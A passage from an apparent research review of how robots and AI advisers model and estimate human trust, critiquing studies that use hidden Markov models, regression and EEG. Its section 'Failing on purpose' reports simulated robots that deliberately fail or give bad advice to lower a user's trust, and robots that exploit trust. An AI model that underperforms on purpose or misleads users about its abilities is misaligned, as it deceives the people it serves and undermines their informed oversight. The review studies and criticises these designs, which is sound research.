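The real-robot experiment also revealed an error in the model. Early successes raised trust more than later ones, particularly with the can and the glass, but the model gives a success the same effect whenever it happens. When Chen and colleagues refitted it with separate values for the first two steps and the last three, the planner chose to clear the can second instead of fourth. They did not test this order on people.

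Mangalindan and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence that estimating trust is useful. Their robot could ask the supervisor to collect an object, which earned one point. On hard attempts, the robot asked for help unless it estimated the probability of high trust to be above 0.73. Eighteen new people worked with both this robot and one that never asked for help. Their median score was 84 with the robot that could ask and 69 with the one that never did (p = 0.0007).

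If the supervisor leaves the robot alone, a hard attempt earns an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4, or 1.25 points. Asking for help is worth 1 point, so trying is better when the chance of being left alone is above 80%. That chance is 0.94 under high trust and 0.43 under low trust, which puts the threshold at about a 73% probability of high trust. Averaged over all supervisors, trying was worth 1.02 points, so a robot with no trust estimate has almost no basis for choosing between trying and asking. Asking for help on a fixed share of hard attempts might also have beaten never asking, but the experiment did not test that.

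Mangalindan and colleagues also compared the trust estimates with people's ratings on an 11-point scale, which they had not used to train their model. The median probability of high trust rose with the ratings. They conclude that the two are equivalent in form, but this overstates the match, because their fitted curve rises only from about 0.86 at a rating of 6 to 0.88 at a rating of 10. The estimate can therefore help identify people with low trust, but it can hardly tell moderate trust from complete trust.

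### Failing on purpose

A user who trusts a robot too much may leave it alone when they should step in. To study this case, Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that broke the glass 90% of the time. If the person does not intervene, moving the glass loses an average of 7.8 points. At first, the planner had the robot start with the glass, because people are most likely to intervene before the robot has gained their trust.

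The researchers then allowed the robot to fail deliberately and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The new plan starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person intervenes, their trust is probably already low, and the robot soon moves on to the glass. If they don't intervene, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person is more likely to stop it when it reaches for the glass.

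The can is a sensible test because the person's response to it reveals much more than their response to a bottle, and failing with it loses fewer points than breaking the glass. The three bottles together are worth at most 0.9 points, so failing with them is worthwhile if it makes the person at least about 12 percentage points less likely to leave the robot alone with the glass. At the original reward of one point per bottle, the drop would have to be at least 38 percentage points.

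Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.33 points, compared with −1.67 for a plan that maximised trust (d = 0.1). Finding how much of this small difference came from deliberate failure would require comparing the plan with one that also maximises reward but can't fail on purpose. No human participants worked with a robot that failed deliberately in response to their trust.

One objection is that the robot manipulates its user by pretending it can't do something it can. Chen and colleagues present deliberate failure as a way to match the user's trust to the robot's real abilities, and so protect the user from a broken glass. They point out that their robot arm can't speak, and that people may ignore a warning once they trust a machine. They give the example of Tesla drivers, who are told to keep their hands on the wheel but may ignore this instruction after thousands of miles without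 trouble.

That is a good reason to doubt warnings, but there are other options. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) describes verbal, visual, audible and physical cues for reducing excessive trust. The arm could also have stopped in front of the glass and waited for the person to take it. In Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment, high trust did not fall when the robot asked for help with a difficult object, and asking sometimes seemed to restore low trust.

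Deliberate failure also gives the user a false impression, because the robot lowers trust by appearing to be bad with bottles when it is actually good with bottles and bad with glasses. The plan works in the model because it uses a single trust level for all objects. Real users might distinguish between objects, as Soh and colleagues' participants did between tasks, and keep trusting the robot with the glass. The model also assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. A user who found out about the deliberate failures would have good reason to expect deception, and later failures, real or staged, might no longer affect their trust as the model predicts.

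A planner can also lower trust because of a mistaken assumption about people. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each of 15 sites. In one version, the robot's model assumes that people who reject its advice do the opposite. When trust is low, the best plan is to give bad advice, so that the person rejects it and does the right thing. The person also sees that the advice was wrong, so trust falls further. When the model instead assumes that people who reject the advice use their own judgement, the robot has no reason to give bad advice.

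Bhat and colleagues' house-search drone planned using the first assumption. Guo, Shi and Yang suggest giving the robot an extra reward for gaining trust and shrinking that reward as the mission goes on. They tested this in simulated missions where trust began at 0.33, the robot was accurate, and people actually did the opposite. The extra reward raised average final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but worsened the mission score from −768 to −833.

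Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, analyse another way robots can exploit trust. When people try to work out a robot's goal by assuming that its actions are rational, a robot that plans with this in mind can use their trust to pursue its goal more efficiently. This isn't always harmful. In their user study, such planning made the robot's behaviour more communicative and people more involved.

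Even when deliberate failure lowers trust, the effect may not last. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and after each one bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Seeing the robot succeed after a failure restored its perceived reliability. A robot that fails with the bottles would therefore need to reach for the glass soon afterwards, before further successes restore the user's trust.

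Deliberate mistakes can also be used only to measure reliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes drills in which an organisation secretly adds errors to the AI assistance a user receives, and the user passes by noticing and rejecting them. The organisation could tell staff that drills take place without saying when, as with fire drills, which would partly address the objection about deception. Accepting a planted error is also stronger evidence of over-reliance than accepting ordinary good advice, because the user has a clear reason to reject the error.

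## Accepted and rejected recommendations: trust as a hidden state

Chen and colleagues asked participants about trust after every object, so the table-clearing model could learn from trust ratings as well as choices. Most decision aids record only which recommendations a user accepted or rejected. Several research groups have fitted models to such records without trust ratings, and they call the hidden state they infer from the choices "trust".

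Papers that predict trust from accepted and rejected recommendations mostly use hidden Markov models. In such a model, a person is always in one of a few states, such as high trust or low trust. No one observes the state, but it affects how likely the person is to accept a recommendation, and it can change from one recommendation to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one and any other inputs the modeller includes, not on earlier states.

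### Working the filter by hand

Suppose that a person accepts a recommendation with probability 0.9 when their trust is high and 0.4 when it is low, and that either state lasts until the next recommendation with probability 0.9. At the start, high and low trust are equally likely. The person then rejects a recommendation, which has a probability of 0.1 under high trust and 0.6 under low trust. By Bayes' rule, the chance of high trust falls to:

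0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.143

Before the next recommendation, the model allows for a change of state:

0.143 × 0.9 + 0.857 × 0.1 = 0.214

If the person accepts this time, the chance of high trust rises to:

0.214 × 0.9 / (0.214 × 0.9 + 0.786 × 0.4) = 0.38

A rejection divides the odds of high trust by 6, and an acceptance multiplies them by only 2.25, so two acceptances don't quite make up for one rejection. This asymmetry follows from the assumption that trusting people rarely reject anything. It is different from the negativity bias in earlier experiments, which concerns how people react to an agent's failures. The estimated probability of high trust never rises above 92%, however many recommendations the person accepts in a row, because the model always allows for a recent change of state.

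In the invented record at the start of this reference, the person accepted two recommendations, rejected the third, accepted the next two, and then repeated that pattern over trials 6 to 10. The same filter gives a 73% chance of high trust after trial 5 and 77% after trial 10, although the person's own trust rating fell from 70 to 64. The filter's input doesn't include the aid's two mistakes in the second half, or the fact that the second rejection was correct. The models in this section therefore let the chance of changing state depend on the agent's performance.

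### Learning the numbers without ratings

In practice, the probabilities aren't known in advance and are usually learned with the Baum-Welch algorithm. *Hidden Markov Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), calls it the forward-backward algorithm and presents it as the key method for unlabeled data.

The algorithm starts from a guess, such as the numbers above. It uses the guess to calculate how likely each state was on each trial, given everything the person did both before and after that trial. For the first five trials of the invented record, this gives:

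| Trial | Response | Chance of high trust, from responses so far | Chance of high trust, from all five responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepted | 69% | 73% |
| 2 | accepted | 81% | 71% |
| 3 | rejected | 33% | 59% |
| 4 | accepted | 56% | 71% |
| 5 | accepted | 73% | 73% |

The rejection at trial 3 looks less like a loss of trust once the model takes the next two acceptances into account.

The algorithm then treats the percentages in the last column as fractions of a trial. They add up to 3.48 trials of high trust, of which 2.89 ended in acceptance, so the new estimate of the acceptance probability under high trust is 2.89 / 3.48, or 0.83. For low trust it is 1.11 / 1.52, or 0.73. The algorithm updates the chance of changing state in a similar way, then repeats the process with the new estimates. Each round makes the recorded responses at least as probable as before, and the algorithm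 stops when the improvement becomes negligible.

In this example the two acceptance probabilities have moved closer together because five trials from one person contain hardly any evidence of two separate states. Researchers therefore pool the records of many people. Even with pooled records, the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Partly for this reason, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) used a different search method in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*.

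The algorithm also doesn't name the states, and swapping them would fit the data equally well. After fitting the model, researchers call the state in which people accept more often "high trust", so the name is an interpretation of the acceptance rates.

### A scouting robot that adjusts its explanations

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) used a model of this kind to decide how much a robot should explain. Participants in an online game searched 15 buildings in each of three missions, as fast as they could. Half the buildings contained gunmen. A robot scouted each building and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds.

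The robot's transparency, meaning how much information it gave, differed between missions. At low transparency, it reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended a type of armour. Medium transparency added a bar showing its sensor reading, and high transparency added both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building, which players could check for themselves. Akash and colleagues removed 25 of the 221 participants, who had each responded extremely slowly at least once, and fitted one model to the other 196.

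The model has two hidden states, trust and workload, and each can be high or low. Its observations are whether the player accepted a recommendation and how long they took to respond. Akash and colleagues assumed that trust affects only acceptance and workload affects only response time, which let them fit the two parts separately. The chance that either state changes depends on the type of armour recommended, whether the previous recommendation was right, and the transparency.

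Players had a 0.87 probability of starting with high trust. They accepted 97.9% of recommendations when their trust was high and 0.3% when it was low. Response times averaged about 3.0 seconds under high workload and 0.7 seconds under low workload.

These acceptance probabilities are so extreme that a single response nearly reveals the trust state. Starting from even odds, one acceptance raises the chance of high trust to 99.7%, and one rejection lowers it to 2%. The inferred trust is therefore almost the same as the player's latest response.

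That response may have depended more on the armour than on the robot. The table gives the average time a building would take for someone who knows only that the robot is right 70% of the time.

| Robot recommends | Chance of gunmen | Time in light armour | Time in heavy armour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 30% | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 70% | 17 seconds | 7 seconds |

Heavy armour is the better choice in both cases. A well-informed player would accept every recommendation of heavy armour and reject every recommendation of light armour, without ever changing their opinion of the robot. The model would infer that their trust kept rising and falling.

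The real players didn't know how accurate the robot was, but the fitted model shows a similar pattern. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the chance of moving to high trust, or staying there, was over 91%. Akash and colleagues describe this as over-trust in low-risk situations and attribute it to players' caution. But cautious players could accept the recommendation without any change in trust. The fitted model can't represent this, because it lets the stakes affect acceptance only by changing trust. Chen and colleagues' model avoids the problem by including the stakes in the person's choice.

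The result for transparency has a similar problem. In most situations, high transparency was the most likely to move players from high trust to low trust. Akash and colleagues think the images helped players notice the robot's mistakes. But a player who rejects one recommendation because an image contradicts it may trust the robot's other recommendations as much as before.

Akash and colleagues then had the robot choose its transparency for each building, using its running estimates of trust and workload. The robot weighed the time players would lose by choosing armour poorly against the time they would take to respond. With equal weights, it never showed the thermal images, because they slowed players down too much. With 91% or 95% of the weight on the choice of armour, it showed the images when a player's trust was very likely to be high, so that the player would look at them before accepting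 its recommendation.

The researchers tested these three policies in two experiments, with data from 197 new players. Players made the best armour choices when the robot always showed the images, but responded faster at low and medium transparency. The adaptive policies fell between constant low and constant high transparency on both measures. The policy with a 91% weight led to better choices than constant medium transparency, but slower responses.

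A designer can therefore use the weights to trade accuracy against speed. But a robot that showed the images at randomly chosen buildings would probably also fall between the two extremes. The experiments didn't include such a robot, so it isn't clear that the trust estimates helped the tested robot choose the right moments to show them.

### Predicting who will accept an AI's advice

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) directly tested how well a model predicted people's choices, whereas the armour experiments tested how well people performed with the robot. Its 245 participants judged whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on seven facts such as age, education and occupation. An AI model recommended an answer each time and was right in 15 of the 20 cases. After each decision, participants found out whether they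 had been correct. They earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

The model has three trust states, a number chosen after comparing versions with two to six. A person's starting state depends on their background and the first case. Later changes of state depend on the current case, the stakes, and whether the AI was right and the person accepted its advice in the previous case. The same factors can also affect acceptance directly, rather than through trust.

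Li and colleagues tested the model on held-out people. They divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and predicted the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. For each held-out person, the model inferred their trust from their responses so far and then predicted their next response. The task was the same throughout, and all the cases came from one pool of 500, so the test doesn't measure how well the model would do on a different task.

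They scored the predictions by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for acceptances and rejections. A model that always predicts acceptance scores badly on this measure because it never identifies a rejection.

The hidden Markov model had the highest macro-F1. It beat three general prediction methods: logistic regression, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and LSTM (a recurrent neural network). It also beat a model in which people weigh the likely gains and losses of accepting a recommendation, and one that updates trust by a fixed formula. The fixed-formula model sometimes predicted the share of people who accepted the recommendation on each trial just as well, but was significantly worse at predicting individual choices.

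Some of this advantage may come from memory rather than from modelling trust. Logistic regression and XGBoost received only the result of the previous trial, while the hidden state can carry information from all of a person's earlier responses. The LSTM also has memory, but it may have had too little data to use it well. Each person's own acceptance rate so far would have been a useful baseline, because it can be calculated without a theory of trust. The simplest rule that Li and colleagues tested instead used the acceptance rate of the people in the training data.

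The states were named "low", "medium" and "high" trust after training, in order of their average acceptance rate. Some of the learned changes between states fit what one would expect of trust. For example, people in the high state were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice.

Other results are harder to explain. People in the low state were 23 percentage points more likely to move up to medium after accepting wrong advice than after accepting correct advice. It would be strange for an AI's mistake to raise trust in it. One possible explanation is that the change of state partly offsets the previous result's direct effect on acceptance, which the model also includes. If so, neither effect can be interpreted on its own.

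### Willing people and easy items

A hidden Markov model can find two states in a log even when no one's trust has changed. Suppose half the users of an aid accept 90% of its recommendations because they are in a hurry, and the other half accept 40% because they like to work out answers themselves. A model with two states would fit their records well, with users almost never switching between states, and it would label the hurried users as highly trusting.

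Now suppose that all users are alike, but they accept 90% of recommendations on hard items and 40% on easy items, which they can solve alone. If the model isn't given the difficulty of each item, and hard and easy items tend to come in runs, it will again find two states. This time, every user's "trust" will rise and fall with the difficulty of the items.

Self-confidence can cause similar confusion, as Williams and colleagues found. They asked people to steer a penguin past obstacles on a screen. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to turn on an assistant that amplified or damped their mouse movements. The researchers fitted a model with separate hidden states for trust and self-confidence to the choices of 340 people and their ratings of their own self-confidence. It gives these probabilities of using the assistant:

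| Self-confidence | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| High | 89% | 10% |
| Low | 50% | 51% |

Using the assistant is strong evidence of trust when a player's self-confidence is high, but if their self-confidence is low, whether they use it is practically no evidence about trust. A model that leaves out self-confidence would still treat every choice as evidence.

The table also implies that the data can hardly distinguish high from low trust among players with low self-confidence, and some of the learned changes in trust look implausible. For example, when the assistant damped their movements, players with low trust and low self-confidence had a 99.8% probability of moving to high trust, whether their performance had clearly improved or clearly declined. Williams and colleagues suggest that players credited the assistant for improvements and blamed themselves for declines. That may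 be right, but the model had little behaviour to learn it from.

### Comparing the hidden state with trust ratings

Researchers can address these objections by asking people how much they trust the agent and comparing the answers with the hidden state. Williams and colleagues collected trust ratings after every round but did not train the model on them. They counted a rating as high if it was above the median for all players. The model's AUC was 0.69 for telling high ratings from low ones and 0.72 for predicting whether players used the assistant, where guessing would give 0.5.

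The hidden state is therefore only moderately related to what people call trust. The test included the same players whose choices had trained the model, so scores for new players could be lower. A simpler predictor, such as whether the player used the assistant in that round, might do as well. In a separate analysis, players' trust ratings were about 29 points higher on a 100-point scale in rounds when they used the assistant than when they didn't, other things being equal. Williams and colleagues don't report how well that choice alone would have separated high ratings from low ones.

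Mangalindan and colleagues also kept trust ratings out of the training data in their study of the robot that asks for help. As the previous section described, the inferred chance of high trust is almost flat between ratings of 6 and 10. The fitted curve is much steeper at lower ratings, rising from 0.46 at a rating of 3 to 0.81 at a rating of 5. However, no one gave a rating below 3, and the estimates varied widely among people who gave middling ratings. The curve doesn't show most of this variation because it follows the median estimate at each rating.

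A clearer match comes from Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*. They recruited 19 people to deliver medicine in a simulated hospital, and kept the data of 16. In each of 60 trials, participants either sent a robot or steered it themselves, and they also did a counting task. Afterwards they rated their trust from 1 to 10. The model, which again did not learn from the ratings, gave these probabilities of sending the robot:

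| Delivery | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| One room (easy) | 100% | 51% |
| Several rooms (hard) | 91% | 46% |

The researchers averaged the ratings and the model's estimates over groups of three trials. On the fitted curve, the chance of high trust rises from 0.16 at a rating of 3 to 0.50 at 5 and 0.89 at 8, so this model does distinguish moderate trust from high trust. In both studies, the researchers conclude that the inferred state and reported trust are "isomorphic", or equivalent in form.

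But the scoring in the delivery task allows another explanation. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned an average of only 12.5 points. Anyone who knew this and cared only about points would have steered every time. People who kept sending the robot may have overestimated it or found steering tedious, and the "high trust" state would include both groups.

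The comparison with ratings can't separate them because it pools all the participants. A model that only separates willing users from unwilling ones could pass the test, as with the pooled ratings at the start of this reference. The researchers also left out the ratings of one person who gave the same answer on every trial, although such ratings could show whether the model predicts changes in trust that the person doesn't report.

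A stronger test would compare changes within each person and check whether the hidden state tracks the ratings better than the person's recent acceptance rate does. Neither study of these robots reports such a test. Researchers can also measure stated trust alongside delegation from the start, as some studies of AI advice do.

Until someone has done this, findings about what changes the hidden state are best treated as findings about reliance. In the delivery study, for instance, the robot gave one of four kinds of message after a failure. People stayed in the high state with probability 0.88 after a denial of responsibility, 0.83 after a short explanation, 0.74 after a long one, and 0.67 after an apology with a promise. If people had sent the robot on all 960 trials, it would have failed about 240 times, or about 60 times per message if the four were equally common. The real numbers were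 smaller, so the differences between messages are uncertain even as measures of whether people send the robot next time.

### Setting acceptance equal to trust

In some models, the system does not need to infer trust. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system that advises construction workers to rest or drink water. A worker's trust is a number from 0 to 1, and the worker follows advice with a probability equal to that number. Bhat and colleagues also assumed this link between trust and behavior for their house-search drone, but the construction study further assumes that the system can observe each worker's trust directly.

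Treating trust as the probability of following advice makes planning much easier, because the system doesn't have to estimate a hidden state. But it also ignores every other reason for following or ignoring advice. Under this assumption, a worker who trusts the system completely takes the break even with a deadline an hour away, and a thirsty worker with no trust won't drink water when told to. In Mangalindan and colleagues' shelf-clearing experiment, people in the low-trust state left the robot alone far more often on easy attempts than on hard ones, so no single trust value could equal both probabilities.

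The assumption also affects the system's decisions. Following the advice takes time away from work, so more trust means a greater expected loss of working time. A system that plans only two steps ahead can therefore withhold advice from workers whose trust would rise sharply if they received it. A system trained to plan further ahead tends to advise these workers more often, because their greater trust leads to better health later. Mollabagher and colleagues compared the two approaches only in simulation. They propose a version in which trust is hidden, and a test with real workers, who may ignore the advice for reasons that have little to do with trust.

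## Game logs and body signals: predicting trust ratings by regression and classification

Researchers who have collected trust ratings can predict them without a theory of how trust changes. They can turn the log into features, which are numbers such as the seconds a person spent in manual control, and train a standard model to predict the rating from them. This is called regression if the rating is a number and classification if it is a category, such as high or low trust. Using people's own ratings to define high trust avoids the main weakness of the hidden Markov models in the previous section. But a flexible model can predict ratings well without detecting any change in trust, for instance by identifying the person or the agent they are using.

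### Taking over from an aiming agent

In *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (2021), Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues had 30 people defend cities from falling missiles in a video game. An agent aimed the gun, while the player fired it and could take over aiming at any time. Each person played three 90-second rounds of increasing difficulty with each of five agents, and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 11 after every round.

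One agent aimed perfectly. The other four were either reliable or unreliable, and their errors were either random or predictable, meaning that they tended to fall on the same side of the target.

| Agent | Average trust | Seconds of manual aiming per round |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Reliable, predictable errors | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| Reliable, random errors | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| Unreliable, predictable errors | 2.2 | 24.2 |
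| Unreliable, random errors | 2.2 | 27.7 |

The two reliable agents were about equally accurate in simulations without a player, but people trusted the predictable one more. A model that counts only the agent's own hits and misses would predict the same trust in both. Using the team's results might improve the prediction, since players destroyed 82% of the missiles with the predictable agent and 72% with the other.

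Daronnat and colleagues used eight features. Manual aiming time measured reliance. Three features measured performance: the share of shots that hit, the share of missiles destroyed, and a combination of the two. The other four were round difficulty, a workload questionnaire, age and gender. Aiming time had the strongest correlation with trust (−0.80), followed by workload (−0.73) and the performance measures (0.50 to 0.61).

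A linear regression on all eight features had a reported R² of 0.915. R² normally means the share of the variance in ratings that a model explains, but it can't mean that here, because the values for single features don't fit their correlations with trust. Age alone had a reported R² of 0.686, although its correlation with trust was only 0.08. Aiming time had the strongest correlation, but its R² was only 0.082.

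These values make sense if the regressions had no intercept, the constant term that lets a regression start from the average rating. R² then measures the improvement over predicting zero for everyone, a very weak baseline on a scale from 1 to 11. Always predicting the average rating of 5.8 would already score about 0.70. The paper reports enough other figures to calculate the usual R², which is zero when every prediction is the average.

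| Prediction based on | Published R² | Usual R² | RMSE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight features | 0.915 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Aiming time, performance and difficulty | 0.893 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| Aiming time and performance | 0.867 | 0.56 | 2.5 |
| Each agent's average rating | – | 0.74 | 2.0 |

The last row is a baseline calculated from the average ratings in the first table. It uses only the identity of the agent, yet it does as well as the best regression. The regressions would have done somewhat better with an intercept, but the baseline still shows how much of the variance comes from differences between the five agents. Everyone took over from the bad agents and gave them low ratings. With these agents, players aimed manually for about as long as in a session with no agent (25 seconds per round).

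A developer would usually want to predict something harder, such as which of two people using the same agent trusts it more, or whether one person's trust has just fallen. The regressions don't separate these variations in trust from the differences between agents. Daronnat and colleagues also report no test on held-out data, so the errors for new players would probably be larger than those reported.

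### Inferring beliefs from followed and ignored advice

A single rating can hide several beliefs, and behaviour may reveal some better than others. Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, studied this with 73 people from a US military school. In each of eight missions, a robot scouted 15 buildings and reported whether each was safe, and it was wrong about three. Participants followed or ignored each report when deciding whether to wear protective gear. After each mission, they answered 43 questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

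The prediction method, nearest neighbour, finds the people whose 15 decisions differ from the new person's in the fewest places and uses their trust ratings to forecast the new person's. For example, one participant in the second mission ignored the robot whenever its stated confidence was below 90%. Five others had made the same decisions. When asked whether the robot was capable of performing its tasks, three of them had answered 6, one 5 and one 4. The method therefore assigned a 60% probability to an answer of 6, and the participant did answer 6. Only 23% of all participants had given that answer.

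Each participant's neighbours were always other people, so this tested prediction on a held-out person. For each question, Pynadath and colleagues counted the participants whose actual answer was more probable based on their neighbours than on the whole group. The table gives some of the results, both for all decision sequences and for only those that at least five people had produced.

| Question about | Better predicted, all sequences | Better predicted, common sequences only |
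|---|---|---|
| The robot's capability | 84% | 75% |
| Trust in the robot's decisions | 82% | 70% |
| Loss of trust after noticing an error | 69% | 53% |
| Understanding how the robot decides | 68% | 52% |
| Trust in one's own decisions without the robot | 65% | 42% |

A slight improvement over the whole group's answers counts as much as a large one in these percentages, so they are not accuracies. Still, people's decisions clearly revealed more about their opinion of the robot than about their confidence in themselves or their understanding of how it worked. The weak result for loss of trust matters because a system designed to repair trust needs an estimate of how much an error has damaged it.

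The timing of the robot's errors also affected the predictions. After five decisions, the method using common sequences beat the baseline for 66% of people when predicting their ratings of the robot's capability, but for only 49% when predicting their ratings of how successful they had been. Most of the robot's errors came later in the mission, so at that point people who would eventually fail had behaved much like those who would succeed.

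Part of the success may come from recognising the kind of robot rather than the person's trust in it. Half of the robots stated how confident they were in each report, and this strongly affected what people did. In 170 cases, a participant's decisions were closest to following every report, and in 160 of these the robot had not stated its confidence. A person's neighbours had therefore often worked with the same kind of robot, which may be why they rated it similarly. But the kind of robot doesn't need to be inferred, so a better baseline would be the average answer of people who had worked with the same kind.

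The method also needs everyone to face the same situations. Pynadath and colleagues could compare the sequences because each participant visited the same buildings in the same order and encountered the same errors. On a new mission, the robot could not compare a user with anyone until other people had completed that mission.

### A decision tree with running totals

Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*. Their 53 participants looked for soldiers in 30 images in each of five sessions, with two days between sessions. For each image, they gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation and made a final decision. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the first image and after every ten images.

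Participants did not find out during a session whether the AI had been right. The next day, everyone saw how their score ranked against other people's. One group also saw their own scores and the AI's, and another saw explanations and correct answers for six of the images. People in many real jobs also learn only later, if at all, whether advice was good.

The features included the participant's number, their first trust rating, the feedback they had received, how often the AI disagreed with their first answer, and how often their final answer matched the AI's. Fer and colleagues tried six standard models, and a decision tree did best, with an R² of 64.9% and an RMSE of 0.72 points.

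They then added running totals so that the model could use information from earlier sets. If the AI disagreed with someone's first answer 2, 4 and 1 times in three sets of ten images, the running total would be 2, then 6, then 7. With these totals and a few changes to the other features, R² rose to 70.4% and RMSE fell to 0.65. For comparison, predicting the average rating every time would give an RMSE of about 1.2.

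A running total is a crude record of disagreements because it counts one from a week ago the same as one from this morning. The total also tends to grow with every set, so it may partly reflect how far into the experiment the person is.

The scores come from ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other nine. Fer and colleagues had 848 rows of data, 16 per person, after removing the first session because trust varied so much in it. The same people evidently appeared in both the training and test data, because otherwise a participant's number couldn't have helped the predictions. Removing that number lowered R² from 69.9% to 60.7%, and removing the first trust rating lowered it to 52.0%. Removing any other single feature changed R² by no more than about two percentage points.

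So the tree predicts mainly from who the person is and how trusting they were at the start. A new user could supply a first rating, but their new participant number would not help the tree predict their trust.

### How random splits inflate accuracy

Suppose participant 17 gives trust ratings of 5, 5, 5.5 and 5.5 during one session, and a random split puts the third rating in the test set and the other three in the training set. A tree can isolate participant 17's rows from that session and predict their average, about 5.2. The error is only 0.3, but the tree has estimated the rating from the ones around it, including a later one. A system in use would not have the later rating yet, and for a new user it would not have the earlier ones either.

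The effect can be large. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows this with EEG-like data (EEG records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) comprising 20 short segments from each of 30 people. A classifier was 97.0% accurate when the segments were split at random, but only 71.0% accurate when each person's segments were all held out together.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that test data should relate to training data in the same way as the data the model will be used on. With the data on the soldier images, Fer and colleagues could have tested the tree for new users by holding out whole people, or for existing users by holding out each person's later sessions.

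Testing a model on people whose data was left out of training gives a more realistic score but doesn't improve the model. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, a reply to Saeb and colleagues, Little describes how a complex model can learn to identify people instead of the condition it is supposed to detect, and argues that splitting the data by person leaves an important problem unsolved. If a trust model has learned to recognise its training participants, researchers still have to find features that work for other people.

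Body signals are especially vulnerable because they drift, so recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is thinking. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* by putting EEG caps on ten watermelons. They cut the recordings into blocks and gave the blocks labels from real experiments on viewing pictures, feeling emotions and listening to speech. When segments from the same block were in both the training and test sets, a simple neural network recovered the labels with 83% to 89% accuracy. When whole blocks were held out for testing, accuracy in the emotion and listening tasks fell to chance.

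### Brain waves and skin conductance

The watermelon result is directly relevant to an early attempt to measure trust with sensors. In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) analysed EEG and skin conductance from 45 people who imagined driving a car with an obstacle detector. On each trial the detector reported an obstacle or a clear road, the participant pressed "trust" or "distrust", and the screen showed whether that choice was correct.

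The detector was always right in one block of trials and right only half the time in another. The researchers labelled every recording from the reliable block "trust" and every recording from the faulty block "distrust". They based these labels on an online experiment in which people's average responses followed the detector's reliability. The labels don't reflect how each of the 45 people felt or responded, so someone who remained suspicious throughout the reliable block was still labelled as trusting.

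The researchers cut the recordings into one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, and calculated 149 features for each window. They trained a separate classifier for each person. Average accuracy was 71.22% when every classifier used the same 12 features, and 78.55% when the features were chosen for each person, usually four or five of them. Going by the published figures, always answering "distrust" would be right a little under 60% of the time.

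The 71.22% accuracy comes from classifiers that used the same list of features but were trained separately for each participant. The researchers chose the features using 33 participants and checked them on the other 12, for whom accuracy was 73.13%. Those 12 also had classifiers trained on their own recordings, so a new user would have to complete both a reliable and a faulty block before the system could work for them.

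Both results may be inflated because the researchers split each person's windows at random into five parts. Many test windows therefore shared half a second of recording with a training window, and every test window came from a block that was also used in training.

This could produce high accuracy without any signal of trust. For example, a participant might slowly become drowsy, so that the average frequency of their brain waves falls from 14 to 10 cycles per second. If the reliable block comes first, its windows will be above 12 and those from the faulty block will be below 12. A classifier trained on a random sample of windows will learn this cutoff and get nearly all the others right. Half the participants had the blocks in the opposite order, but this normal protection doesn't help here because each person has their own classifier, which can learn the opposite rule.

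Another problem with the individual feature sets is that Akash and colleagues picked the features that gave each person's classifier the fewest errors, then measured accuracy on the same data. With 149 features and about 129 windows per person, some features will fit by chance, so this selection could explain part of the seven-point advantage of individual features. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) advises choosing features within the training data only, and splitting recordings by session, block or person.

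The researchers had the participants' button presses and the detector's record, but didn't compare the sensors with either. The detector's record would have been a strong baseline. If the blocks were 20 trials each, a rule that predicts "distrust" whenever the detector has made an error in the last three trials would be right on about 88% of trials, without any sensors. This rule only identifies when the detector is unreliable, but that is also what the labels represent.

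Brain activity may still carry some information about trust. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 30 people used three music recommenders that predicted their tastes with 80%, 50% or 20% accuracy. Slow brain waves over the front of the head were weaker on average with the most accurate recommender, which people also trusted most. The study did not try to predict individual ratings, and inferring one person's trust at one moment is much harder than finding a difference between averages.

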